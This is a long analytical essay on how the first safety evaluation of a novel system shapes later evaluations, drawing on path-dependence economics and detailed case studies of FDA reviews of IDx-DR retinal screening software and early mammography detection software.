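# How the first evaluation of a novel AI system becomes the template for its successors

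## What it means for a first evaluation to become a template

A safety evaluation is a formal check of whether a product or system is safe enough to use. For most products, a test already exists. A company with a new kettle, for example, runs the existing test for kettles and reports the result. But nobody had written a test for the first large nuclear power reactors, the first computers that had to keep one user's secrets from another, the first software to diagnose a disease without a doctor, or the first general-purpose language models. Reviewers had to improvise a way to judge whether each was safe enough.

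A first-of-kind evaluation is the first formal safety review of a type of system for which no agreed test exists. Its reviewers must choose which risks to examine, how to test for them, what to measure and where to set the pass mark, all with very little evidence. For the first program that reads chest X-rays, for example, reviewers could count only the tumours it misses or count false alarms too. They could test it alone on stored images or watch doctors use it on a busy ward, and they could require it to match an average radiologist or beat a good one. Nobody knows yet which of these choices will matter, because nobody has used such a program at scale. Reviewers of the second program have an easier job because they can reuse the first test.

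A first evaluation becomes a template when later evaluations reuse parts of it, such as the risks considered, the test design, the measures, the pass mark, or the format of the report. They may keep some of these parts and change others. For example, reviewers may raise the pass mark several times without ever reconsidering the list of risks.

That list matters because of blind spots, the risks or conditions of use that an evaluation does not measure and so cannot report. If reviewers test the X-ray program alone, the scores cannot show whether a doctor stops looking carefully once the program has called an image clear. A hundred later programs can pass the same test, and it will still miss this problem. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) describes how such a gap can stay hidden in the AI industry when a model passes its tests, nothing goes wrong after release, and people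 take this as validation of the tests as well as the model. That inference is weak because people would also see no problems if the harm were rare, slow or uncounted.

Path dependence means that early choices change which later choices are easy or likely. Lock-in is when people know of a better method but do not adopt it, because switching is too hard or because no single party gains by switching first. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, makes a similar distinction, in which path dependence makes some later choices harder and lock-in effectively rules them out.

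### Five routes from the first test to the next

The plainest route is legal precedent. A regulator writes the first test into a rule and every later applicant has to meet it, as happens under De Novo classification, the procedure by which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) creates a new class for a medical device with no predecessor. In *Path Dependence*, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), the best-known sceptics about lock-in, argue that markets rarely get stuck with bad choices, but they are "less sanguine" about places "where law evolves from law", because law is less able to make sudden jumps. Still, the version that law preserves may not be the first. Liebowitz and Margolis also cite Kobayashi and Ribstein, who found a strong pull towards uniformity when US states adopted statutes for limited liability companies, but found that the first version of a provision was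 not especially likely to become the standard one.

People under time pressure may copy earlier work even when no rule requires it. In *Path Dependence*, the economic historian Douglas Puffert describes how the engineer George Stephenson reused the track width of a mining tramway near Newcastle for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, opened in 1830, without investigating which width would be best. Other builders treated that line as the model, and over half the world's railway routes now have its gauge. Haste plays a larger part in Puffert's account of nuclear power, where Cold War politics rushed a reactor design from submarines into civilian use before anyone had properly compared the alternatives. Both cases involve hardware, so they are only analogies for copied tests, but AI developers face similar pressure. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* points out that any evaluation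 that might delay a release is a competitive handicap. A team with a few weeks to test a model will probably look for a published method before inventing one. Parts of OpenAI's 2023 evaluation of its language model GPT-4 reappear in later evaluations.

People also reuse evaluations because they need comparable results. A score means little on its own, and they want to know whether the new system did better than the last one. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) describe how AI benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring method, become de facto standards for this reason. Their example is RealToxicityPrompts, which uses an automatic scoring tool to rate how hateful or toxic a model's output is. It remains part of larger test suites despite known biases, even though the scoring tool was about to shut down when they wrote.

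Investment in test tools and staff works more slowly. A laboratory buys rigs, writes software and trains people for one procedure, and these investments lose value if the procedure changes. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (Mabrok, 2026) makes the same point about science as a whole: researchers who spent years mastering a method have strong reasons to keep using it even if a better one exists, and reviewers trained in the old method judge the new one more harshly. Mabrok argues from case histories and does not measure the effect, so its size is unknown.

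Finally, developers design their products to pass. Branford and Kraft note the suspicion that developers pick training examples that closely resemble the test items on SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark. They also quote Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, saying that the Llama 4 team used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. These practices make a score a weaker measure of anything outside the test. They also give every developer who has worked to pass the old test a reason to dislike a new one.

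### Why the next evaluator keeps the old test

In each of these routes, using a test once makes it more attractive to use again. Economists call this increasing returns. The standard model is in W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

People arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies, A and B, which nobody owns or promotes. Each person's payoff depends partly on how many earlier people chose the same technology. In the basic version, half the people prefer A, which gives them 10 points to B's 8, and the other half have the reverse preference. Every ten earlier adoptions of a technology add 1 point to its payoff. At first, market shares fluctuate with who happens to arrive. But once A is more than 20 adoptions ahead, even people who prefer B do better with A, and everybody chooses it from then on. Mathematically,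 the lead is a random walk with an absorbing barrier on each side.

Arthur's other version, in which everyone has the same tastes, shows how the outcome can be bad. A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 1 with every ten adoptions, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. The first person chooses A, which makes A better still for the next person, so nobody ever adopts B. Each person chooses the better option at the time, yet after 90 adoptions A is worth 19, whereas B would have been worth 31 after as many. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), an earlier version of Arthur's paper, sums up the properties of such a process: the result may be inefficient, small incentives will not shift it, it cannot be predicted from costs and preferences, and minor early events can decide it.

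The same arithmetic applies to safety tests. Suppose, for illustration, that an old test is worth 5 to an evaluator on its merits and a better one is worth 8. Each earlier system scored on a test adds 1 to that test's value, because the evaluator can compare the new result with that system's.

| Earlier systems scored on the old test | Old test | Better test, starting afresh | Better test, with earlier systems rescored |
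|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| 2 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 11 |
| 4 | 9 | 8 | 12 |

If the better test appears after two systems have been evaluated, the next evaluator switches to it. After three, the two tests are tied. After four, the old test is worth 9 and the better one still 8, so the evaluator keeps the old test, which raises its value to 10 for the next evaluator. Switching at that point would not help even in the long run, because the new series of results would always be one point behind (8, 9, 10 against 9, 10, 11). Evaluators would gain from switching only if someone also ran the four earlier systems through the better test. It would then be worth 12 to the next evaluator and stay 3 points ahead at every evaluation after that.

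A single evaluator may not gain enough to justify rescoring the old series. Suppose rescoring takes effort worth 10. The benefits across four evaluations would make up for that effort, but the evaluator who does the rescoring would get only 3, and the rest would go to people who did none of the work. The work also grows with every system added to the old series, and it may become impossible, for instance if a developer has withdrawn an early model and nobody can run it any more.

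In the second version of Arthur's example, the better technology starts out worse and would overtake its rival later. Here, the better test is better from the start but loses because it came late. This is more likely for a first-of-kind evaluation, because the first reviewers did not know enough to design the better test.

### The keyboard dispute

Economists have argued for decades about whether any of this happens outside a model, mostly over typewriters. The argument began with *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985). Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the keys of his early typewriter by trial and error so that the metal typebars would jam less often, and in 1873 the arms maker Remington took over manufacture. The layout had no great lead at the start of the 1880s. There were probably not many more than 5,000 such machines in the United States, and rival designs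 without typebars did not need the arrangement. Touch typing was then introduced, and it was taught on Remington's keyboard from the beginning.

David gives three reasons the QWERTY layout became fixed. Typists' training had to match their machines, so each was worth more where the other was common. The cost of the whole system fell as more people used it. Retraining typists was hard, while changing a machine's keys was cheap, so manufacturers adapted to the typists. The industry was settling on QWERTY by the mid-1890s, just as engineering progress was removing the original reason for it. David thought this was the wrong system, and cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak keyboard paid for itself within ten days.

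Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, disputed that last claim and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. They later pointed out that Lieutenant Commander August Dvorak supervised the Navy study. Their wider objection, which is the one that matters for safety tests, was that a choice's persistence does not prove it was a mistake. The choice may still be the best one, or it may look poor in hindsight although nobody could have known better at the time, and changing it now would cost more than it is worth. Liebowitz and Margolis reserve the charge of failure for third-degree path dependence, where people fail to adopt a better alternative that is known and feasible and whose benefits exceed all the costs of switching. They doubt that markets produce many such cases, because somebody can usually profit by fixing the problem. The owner of a better technology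 can subsidise its first users, and a large firm can switch alone. Sony's Betamax video format lost to VHS despite a two-year head start.

The sceptics have the stronger case on the keyboard itself. Puffert, who sides with David on the importance of history, puts QWERTY's disadvantage at around 10 percent, citing the ergonomics expert Donald Norman, and accepts that switching would not be worthwhile. *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) finds that the layout was close to the best available solution to a serious but temporary problem in 1873. In a 2009 laboratory study quoted in Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), Hossain and Morgan looked for markets that stayed with an inferior product and found none.

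British coal wagons are a harder case for the sceptics. According to research by Scott that Puffert reports, replacing the small, antiquated wagons of the early twentieth century would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 percent. The wagons stayed until the government nationalised the railways and mines after the Second World War. Collieries owned many of them, and regulation obliged the railways either to carry them or to pay heavy compensation, so the savings would not have gone to the party that had to act. Another historian, Van Vleck, defends the small wagons as suited to small deliveries, though Scott found that few coal users benefited from those. If Scott is right, rules written for an earlier period kept a bad arrangement in place for decades, and changing the rules ended it quickly.

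Safety evaluation looks more like the case of the wagons than that of the typewriters. Selling society a stricter test is not a reliable way to get rich, so the entrepreneur on whom Liebowitz and Margolis count is often missing. Evaluators do have one advantage over typists, because a regulator can order them all to switch on the same day. This matters because much of the difficulty is uncertainty about what others want. *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (Farrell and Saloner, 1985) showed that firms with identical preferences and complete information will not get stuck on an inferior standard, whereas firms with incomplete information can. Still, the sceptics are right that anyone who calls an old test a failure should first have to identify a better one that people knew about, could have used, and that was worth the expense and effort.

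### What a template is good for

Evaluators have good reason to build on earlier tests. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that different evaluations of an AI system's values can give very different results depending on simple details of the experiment. If each developer designs its own test, a reader cannot tell whether a better score reflects a safer system or an easier test. A shared template removes that doubt, at least for the things it measures.

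Developers also learn from a first evaluation what reviewers will want. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) compared the first medical device in a new category with the devices that followed, using approval records from 1977 to 2007. The pioneers spent 7.2 months (34 percent) longer in regulatory approval. By Stern's rough estimate, a delay of that length costs at least 7 percent of a company's total spending to get a new high-risk device approved and on sale. Approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, and they fell meaningfully once the regulator published objective guidelines, so much of the delay seems to come from not knowing what evidence to submit. These findings are good evidence for the value of predictable requirements, but they don't show whether the faster reviews were equally good at catching dangerous devices.

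A template also sets a minimum level of evidence. A hurried developer finds it hard to drop a test that every competitor has run and every reader expects. But the minimum can also become the most that developers do. According to *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, each generation of AI systems released without catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next.

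Weighing these benefits against the blind spots takes actual histories, and four questions allow a reactor rule to stand beside a language-model test:

1. What did the first evaluation measure?
2. How did later evaluators carry it over, and by which of the five routes?
3. What did it miss, and did anyone know at the time?
4. What did it take to change it: new evidence, an accident, a new law, or somebody willing to pay for the switch?

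## The first autonomous diagnostic AI: IDx-DR and the rules written from its review

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, is the leading cause of blindness among working-age adults, according to *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026). Because it often causes no symptoms until late, leading medical societies recommend a yearly eye examination for people with diabetes (*Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*), but many do not get one.

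In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program from the Iowa company IDx that looks for diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the retina taken at a primary care office. The patient gets either a referral to an eye specialist or advice to repeat the test in a year, and no clinician has to read the images. Earlier software, such as programs that mark suspicious areas on mammograms, left the final decision to a doctor. According to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff et al., 2018), IDx-DR was the first AI system the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis on its own.

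### From one review to a rule for the class

Under US law, a single review of this kind can produce a rule for every later device of the same type. The process has five steps.

1. A device with no predecessor starts in class III, the highest risk class, and needs premarket approval, the most demanding kind of review.
2. The company can instead file a De Novo request. This asks the FDA to put the device in a lower class because its risks are low or moderate and the agency can control them.
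3. The FDA reviews the evidence, lists the risks and matches each with measures that reduce it. For a moderate-risk device, these measures become special controls, which are requirements for every device in the class.
4. If the FDA grants the request, it creates a new class with its own regulation. The first device can go on sale.
5. Later companies apply for 510(k) clearance. They must meet the special controls and show that their device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. In practice this means the same intended use, and no technical differences that raise new questions of safety or effectiveness.

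The third step decides what the template will contain. The FDA's review summary, available on Innolitics' *IDx-DR* page in an online database of device records, lists three risks: false positives, false negatives, and operators who fail to take usable pictures. The special controls address these risks with clinical testing, software checks, training and labelling, but include no test specifically for any other risk.

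IDx's request was dated 12 January 2018, and the FDA granted it on 11 April. BioCentury's *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy* reported at the time that the decision opened the 510(k) route to similar devices, with IDx-DR as the predicate. The FDA did not publish the formal order, *Medical Devices; Ophthalmic Devices; Classification of the Retinal Diagnostic Software Device*, until January 2022. By then, it had already cleared a competitor under the new regulation's number.

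Stern found that the first device in a category usually waits longer for approval than its followers, but IDx-DR did not wait long. Jones Day's *FDA Permits Marketing of First Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Device* (2018) mentions one likely reason: the FDA had given the device Breakthrough Device designation, which speeds up review. The newest device in the class took about seven months.

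### The trial

IDx enrolled 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary care sites. All were at least 22 years old and had no symptoms or previous diagnosis of retinopathy. For part of the study, IDx sought patients with high blood sugar so that enough participants would have the disease. The camera operators had never photographed an eye. After four hours of training, they took two pictures of each eye with one camera model, the Topcon NW400, and retook any picture the software rejected.

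To score the software, IDx needed a reference standard, an independent judgement of who had the disease. At the same visit, a professional photographer took wider, stereoscopic photographs through dilated pupils and a scan of the retina's thickness. Three expert readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded these without seeing the software's results, and the majority grade served as the standard.

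The trial's two main measures were sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the software flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the software clears. The thresholds were 85 percent for sensitivity and 82.5 percent for specificity. Of the 819 people with usable results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and IDx-DR flagged 173 of them, a sensitivity of 87.4 percent. It cleared 556 of the other 621, a specificity of 89.5 percent. Abràmoff and colleagues report 87.2 and 90.7 percent because they correct for the deliberate recruitment of sicker patients.

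IDx-DR narrowly passed the sensitivity threshold, but the result depends on which patients are counted. Thirty-five participants had no completed expert grade. In the FDA summary's worst-case calculation, which assumes that all of them had the disease, sensitivity falls to 80.7 percent, below the threshold. That case is unlikely, but a threshold means little without a rule for how to count missing patients.

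A smaller study tested consistency. Three operators using two cameras photographed 24 people ten times each. For 23 of the people, IDx-DR gave the same result for every usable set of pictures.

### What became law

The current text of the regulation, 21 CFR 886.1100, is in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Much of it reads like a general description of what IDx had just done.

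| IDx-DR's review | 21 CFR 886.1100 |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity, specificity and the share of positive and negative results that were correct | Requires all four, with confidence intervals |
| Thresholds of 85% and 82.5% | Sets no number |
| Consistency study with three operators and two cameras | Requires data on variability due to the user and the camera, but sets no sample size or minimum agreement |
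| Four hours of training for novice operators | Requires a training programme and a test of its effect, but sets no length |
| Ten primary care sites | Requires testing "under anticipated conditions of use" |
| Grades from three expert readers | Names no reference standard |
| 900 participants | Sets no minimum |
| Warning that IDx-DR does not look for other diseases | Requires a warning against use beyond the approved purpose |
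| Plan for deciding which software changes need a new review | Requires such a plan |

The FDA's regulation specifies the kinds of evidence an applicant must provide but not how strong the results must be. Reviewers can therefore raise or lower the standard without changing the regulation, but applicants cannot learn from it how good a device has to be.

The lack of a reference standard requirement is more surprising. A neighbouring regulation from 2016, for devices that detect misaligned eyes, requires comparison with "a clearly defined reference standard" and gives a full eye examination as an example. It also requires a representative patient population. The FDA could have included similar wording for retinal software. Without it, a company could propose a weaker standard, such as one doctor's reading of the same photographs, and rejecting that standard would depend entirely on the reviewers'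 judgement.

### The successors

Innolitics' *PIB · Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Device* lists eight devices or updates from four companies that the FDA had authorised in this class by July 2026. The regulation covers software for retinal diseases in general, but all eight are for diabetic retinopathy.

EyeArt, from the California company Eyenuk, came second. Eyenuk launched its trial before any predicate existed and designed it to support a De Novo request. Once IDx-DR was on the market, the company could use the 510(k) route instead. The FDA cleared EyeArt in August 2020. According to the application summary reproduced in Innolitics' *EyeArt*, 942 people consented to take part and 655 were included in the analysis.

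| Removed from EyeArt's analysis | People | IDx-DR's trial |
|---|---|---|
| Did not meet the study's entry criteria | 27 | Had its own entry criteria |
| Younger than 22 | 24 | Enrolled only people aged 22 or older |
| Enrolled at retina specialists' sites | 122 | Enrolled only at primary care sites |
| Had a recorded history of retinopathy | 96 | Enrolled only people with no previous diagnosis |
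| Did not complete the study | 18 | Lost 8 people this way |

The three middle rows remove 242 people, and each row makes EyeArt's patients more like IDx-DR's. Eyenuk said it removed them to match the people for whom it proposed to sell the device. A 510(k) applicant needs the same intended use as its predicate, so Eyenuk had a clear incentive to choose a population like IDx-DR's. The filing does not prove this was the motive. Eyenuk describes the criteria as prespecified, and it kept 275 people from general eye clinics, a setting IDx had not tested.

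The filing is also some evidence against the idea that EyeArt's trial simply copied IDx-DR's. The two trials used the same reading centre and grading scale and similar photographs, although Eyenuk had designed its trial without a predicate. Both companies were probably following established practice in eye research. If the trials had run a few years apart, these similarities would have looked like copying.

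A later change to EyeArt's intended users is better evidence of convergence. In 2020, EyeArt was for people not yet diagnosed with *more than mild* retinopathy. Eyenuk's *EyeArt 510(k) Summary* (2023) specifies people not yet diagnosed with any retinopathy, the same condition as IDx-DR's.

IDx, by then called Digital Diagnostics, meanwhile updated its product. The 2021 version included no new clinical data, and Innolitics' *IDx-DR* entry for that update refers back to the 2018 trial. For version 2.3 in 2022, the company replaced the software that checks image quality. It tested the new version on images from the original trial, according to the summary in Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*. Of the 892 people who had completed that trial, 850 had usable images and expert grades. Sensitivity was 87.7 percent and specificity 90.1 percent, almost the same as before.

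This is a sensible way to check that an update has broken nothing, because both versions analyze the same pictures. It is a weaker test of this particular change. In a clinic, an operator takes another picture when the software rejects the first one, whereas the stored data contain only the retakes prompted by the old software. Digital Diagnostics did test the new interface with untrained users, but in a simulation. If developers reuse one set of patients, they may also gradually tune the software to them, even unintentionally.

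AEYE-DS, from AEYE Health, is a clearer case of a newcomer following the first trial. Between October 2020 and November 2021, the company enrolled 531 people at eight sites. According to the summary in Innolitics' *AEYE-DS*, the trial used the same camera as IDx-DR's, novice operators, a professional photographer at the same visit, and grades from an independent reading centre.

AEYE's pass marks were different. It set goals of 82 percent for sensitivity and 87 percent for specificity, and the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval, which is the margin for chance, had to clear each goal. IDx-DR's intervals began at 81.9 and 86.9 percent, so it would have missed both goals by a tenth of a point. Rounded to whole numbers, these figures are exactly AEYE's goals. This could be a coincidence, but it looks as though the first device's results became the standard for a successor without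 being written into the law.

The FDA did not treat those goals as fixed. AEYE's software met both goals when tested with one image per eye but missed the specificity goal with two, and the FDA cleared both uses. In July 2026 it also cleared iPredict-DR, from the New York company iHealthScreen, with a sensitivity of 85.6 percent and an interval that began at 80.3. According to the FDA's summary (2026), iHealthScreen evaluated its device by "the same methods utilized for the cleared predicate". That predicate was the 2021 version of IDx-DR, which had no new clinical data. Citing an update instead of the original does little harm in a family this small, but a long chain of such citations can drift from the original, which is a bigger concern in radiology.

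Consistency results vary more than accuracy results. IDx reported 99.6 percent agreement across repeated tests of the same person. Agreement between operators was 90.3 percent for EyeArt. For iPredict-DR it was 91 percent, against a minimum of 80 percent set in the company's own study. The three studies calculated agreement slightly differently, but all of them satisfy a rule that requires consistency to be measured without setting a minimum.

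### The same accuracy in a different clinic

In IDx-DR's trial, 173 of 238 positive results were correct, or 73 percent. This share is the positive predictive value, and the regulation requires every applicant to report it. It depends on how common the disease is among the people tested (the prevalence) as well as on the software:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

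About 24 percent of the people in the trial's analysis had more than mild retinopathy, partly because IDx had looked for patients likely to have it. If a clinic tests 1,000 people and only 10 percent have the disease, IDx-DR flags about 87 of the 100 who have it and wrongly flags about 95 of the 900 who do not. Only 87 of the 182 positive results, or 48 percent, are correct. About 98 percent of the negative results are correct, compared with 96 percent in the trial.

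Later trials bear this out. In the table, EyeArt's figures count eyes and the others count people.

| Trial | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive results that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EyeArt 2020, eye clinics, patients enrolled in sequence | 10.5% | 94.9% | 86.7% | 46% |
| AEYE-DS 2024, handheld camera, second study | 12% | 93% | 89% | 53% |
| AEYE-DS 2024, handheld camera, first study | 12% | 92% | 94% | 68% |
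| AEYE-DS 2022, one image per eye | 12.3% | 93.0% | 91.4% | 60% |
| EyeArt 2020, primary care, sicker patients permitted | 15.5% | 92.9% | 85.6% | 54% |
| IDx-DR 2018 | 24% | 87.4% | 89.5% | 73% |
| iPredict-DR 2026 | 24.7% | 85.6% | 91.8% | 77% |

The two devices with the highest figures in the last column have the lowest sensitivity. Their figures are higher mainly because their trials included more people with the disease. A table in AEYE's 2022 application compares its own result with two images per eye, 54 percent, with IDx-DR's 73 percent. Yet AEYE-DS had much higher sensitivity in that test (94.7 percent against 87.4) and only slightly lower specificity (88.6 against 89.5). At the prevalence in IDx-DR's trial, its figure would also have been about 73 percent. AEYE does explain elsewhere in the summary that prevalence affects the figure.

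The present rule requires the right measure, but in a form that can mislead readers who compare the values. A regulation could fix this without new trials by requiring every applicant to recalculate the value at one or two standard prevalences.

### Other diseases, other cameras and care after the test

The FDA knew in 2018 that IDx-DR screened for only one disease. The label warns that people with diabetes may have a higher risk of glaucoma, which damages the optic nerve, and that IDx-DR does not screen for it. Patients should still see an eye specialist to be checked for it.

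The FDA's case for the device relies on this warning. The agency reasoned that a false negative was tolerable partly because some of these patients would have their yearly specialist examination anyway, which would provide another chance to find the disease. It also argued that a false positive adds little risk, since the patient should be seeing a specialist once a year regardless. But the main benefit the FDA identified was better access to screening, and the people who gain most from this are those who do not see a specialist. They may not have a later examination to catch an error. Some patients might even skip the specialist because of a negative result. The trial ended on the day of the visit, so it could not show whether this happens, and the special controls do not require anyone to find out.

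The template has worked well for cameras. IDx's trial tested a single camera model, and the FDA limited the device to that model. Companies that wanted to add a camera had to show that it worked. Eyenuk ran a new study, with 171 people in its accuracy analysis, to add the Topcon camera to EyeArt. AEYE ran two, with 317 and 362 people, for a handheld camera (FDA, 2024). Digital Diagnostics tested its own handheld version at eight primary care sites in 2023. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* says that the FDA advised on the design of that study, and that the new camera covers less of the retina with lower contrast. The restriction to one camera was obvious from the start, and a company could make money by removing it.

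Nobody had the same incentive to compare rival products, but *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study* (Lee et al., 2021) tested seven screening algorithms from five companies. All seven were run on 311,604 images from 23,724 US veterans, regardless of image quality. Sensitivity ranged from 51 to 86 percent, and most of the algorithms did no better than the human graders who had originally screened the veterans.

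The study shows how far products with the same purpose can differ, and how useful it is to test them on the same images. Under 21 CFR 886.1100, each company instead tests its own product on its own patients, so the results are less comparable than the shared template's uniform list of measures suggests. The study does not show that the FDA's test fails, because only one of the seven algorithms had FDA authorisation and the conditions were harder than in an FDA trial, where an operator can retake a bad picture.

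Results outside FDA trials can also be good. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, a paper on training software to find retinal damage, cites a study by Heydon and colleagues of 30,405 consecutive screening episodes in England's national programme. In that study, EyeArt found 95.7 percent of the cases that needed referral.

Finding a case helps the patient only if treatment follows, so the regulation requires a warning that follow-up care is critical. The ACCESS trial (Wolf et al., 2024) randomly assigned young people with diabetes either to an AI eye examination at their diabetes clinic or to a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the AI group completed an examination, compared with 22 percent of the referral group. Of the 25 people whose AI result was abnormal, 16 went on to see a specialist, a much higher rate than the referral group's 22 percent and a strong argument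 for the technology. The other 9 did not, and sensitivity does not measure that loss. The trial was small, and its participants were aged 8 to 21, younger than the adults for whom the FDA authorised IDx-DR.

### How demanding the template was

Whatever the first test missed, every company that entered this market afterwards ran a serious trial, although testing the software on a stock of old photographs would have been far cheaper. EyeArt, AEYE-DS and iPredict-DR all have prospective studies, which recruit patients and then test them. These studies ran at several sites and used grades from an independent reading centre. iHealthScreen enrolled 922 people to test iPredict-DR, and Dvey-Aharon and colleagues count more than 1,200 patients across AEYE-DS's three studies.

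The regulation was only partly responsible. Eyenuk had planned its trial before the regulation existed, because the De Novo route also required strong evidence. The regulation's text also doesn't require a prospective study or expert grades. The example of IDx-DR and the expectations of FDA reviewers probably had a large influence, though both are less durable than a written rule.

One clause does push newcomers towards new trials, because it requires them to show how results vary with the user and the camera. Ordinary stored photographs cannot show how results differ when three operators photograph the same eye. Digital Diagnostics could rely on old data for version 2.3 because its first trial had already supplied this evidence. The template is therefore stricter for a new company than for the one whose trial shaped it. This protects patients from untested products, but it also lets Digital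 Diagnostics support its updates for years with the oldest evidence in the class, from people IDx enrolled before 2018.

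## Mammography detection software: what the 1998 approval tested and what later studies found

IDx-DR gives its result without a doctor, so testing the software comes close to testing the whole service. Most medical AI only advises a doctor, so patients benefit only if the doctor does better with the advice than without it. Abbineni and Allison's *A Brief Chronology of Computer-Assisted Device Evolution* lists the ImageChecker M1000 as the first detection software the FDA approved for mammograms, in June 1998. Its maker, R2 Technology of California, had good evidence that the software could spot cancers radiologists had missed, but much less evidence that radiologists would find more of them when using it.

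Clinics use mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast, to screen women without symptoms. If the radiologist sees something suspicious, the clinic recalls the woman for more images or a biopsy. With ImageChecker, the radiologist first read the films. The software then marked suspicious areas on a digital copy, and the radiologist looked at those areas again. R2 designed the software to catch visible signs of cancer that radiologists had overlooked. According to the FDA (1998), US radiologists were missing about 20 cancers for every 80 they found, and in about half of those 20 they had overlooked visible signs.

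R2 took the device through premarket approval, the FDA's strictest route, which is for class III devices. A company on this route must show with its own evidence that the device is reasonably safe and effective, and must file a supplement for approval of any significant change. The FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record for ImageChecker lists 26 supplements. Diagnostic Imaging's *R2 garners PMA approval from FDA for ImageChecker CAD workstation* (1998) reported that R2 hoped its choice would force rivals down the same arduous route and weed out those that couldn't afford it.

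### The evidence in 1998

The FDA announced that ImageChecker had raised radiologists' detection rate from about 80 cancers in 100 to almost 88. It cited company studies covering more than 40,000 mammograms. Burhenne (2000), in *Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography*, describes how the research worked:

1. The researchers collected 1,083 mammograms that had led to a cancer diagnosis, along with 427 earlier mammograms from the same group of women.
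2. Panels of radiologists reread the earlier films without knowing the outcome. They judged that 115 of the 427 showed enough to justify a recall.
3. The software analysed the films and correctly marked the cancer in 89 of those 115 cases, or 77 percent.
4. Separately, the researchers recorded how often 14 radiologists recalled women before and after their clinics installed the system. The rate was 8.3 percent before and 7.6 percent after, so there was no sign of extra false alarms.

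The third step measures the software and the fourth measures the radiologists, but neither measures how many more cancers radiologists find when they see the marks. Burhenne wrote cautiously that the software "could have potentially helped" reduce missed cancers. The FDA was less careful in its announcement. Its figure of almost 88 seems to come from adding 77 percent of the 10 overlooked cancers, or 7.7, to 80. If so, it assumes that radiologists act on every correct mark.

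The recall rate alone does not show whether a radiologist who recalls fewer women is raising fewer false alarms or missing more cancers.

R2 had a good reason for not counting extra cancers in ordinary screening. Only about 4 or 5 in every 1,000 women screened have breast cancer, and researchers later estimated that a study would need about 750,000 mammograms to measure the software's effect on sensitivity reliably. But a much cheaper option was to give radiologists a set of films containing many known cancers and compare their readings with and without the software.

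People had suggested this to the FDA before R2 applied. The FDA (1996) opened a January 1996 workshop on evaluating computer-aided diagnosis by saying that it was starting work on written guidance that day. John Kennedy, a statistical consultant, called for evaluations on the same patients with and without the device. Paul Krieger, of a large laboratory company, warned that people reading cervical smears with computer help might become complacent and detect less. He also feared that new standards of care would arise "by default" because there were so few studies of patient outcomes. The 1998 approval was closer to another view expressed at the workshop, that software which only aids a diagnosis should not have to meet the standard for software that makes one.

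### How the test spread

In January 2002 the FDA approved two competitors, MammoReader and Second Look. Their approved uses are worded almost identically to ImageChecker's, and their tests have the same two parts.

| | ImageChecker | MammoReader | Second Look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier mammograms of women later diagnosed | 427 | 327 | 377 |
| Missed cancers that reviewers thought justified action | 115 | 165 | 177 |
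| Share of those that the software marked | 77% | 64% | 63% |
| Recall or further work-up without the software | 8.3% | 15.1% | 16.6% |
| Recall or further work-up with the software | 7.6% | 18.1% | 17.2% |

Second Look and MammoReader needed premarket approval, so they could not rely on equivalence to an earlier device, but their similarity to ImageChecker still simplified their review. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2002) for Second Look explains that the agency did not send the application to its outside advisers because the information "substantially duplicates" what they had already reviewed. The agency gave the same reason for MammoReader. The advisers had endorsed ImageChecker unanimously, according to The Gray Sheet's *R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel*, so the two later products reached the market partly because of the advisers'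 judgement of ImageChecker.

The newer studies improved on the first. Second Look's maker recognised that a radiologist might look at a correct mark and dismiss it. It therefore weighted each marked cancer by the share of three panel radiologists who had called for action without the software, which reduced the count from 111 to about 80. This correction is sensible, but it still only estimates what radiologists would do.

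MammoReader's maker came closest to running the missing test. Ten radiologists read 300 routine mammograms, with five using the software on each case and five not. Hardly any women in a routine sample of 300 have cancer, so the study could measure only false alarms, which rose by a fifth. In its summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *SECOND LOOK (P010038)*, the FDA calls the increase acceptable given the earlier detection of cancer. It also says the study behind the detection estimate may have overstated the benefit, because the study's reviewers already knew where the cancers were.

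During the Second Look study, radiologists requested further work-up for 16.6 percent of women before looking at the software's marks. The same radiologists had requested it for 13.3 percent in the months before the study. The FDA took this difference as evidence that the software's own effect, half a percentage point, was trivial next to normal variation. The difference should have caused more concern, because it may also mean that radiologists behave differently when someone is studying them, in which case a short trial is a poor guide to everyday use.

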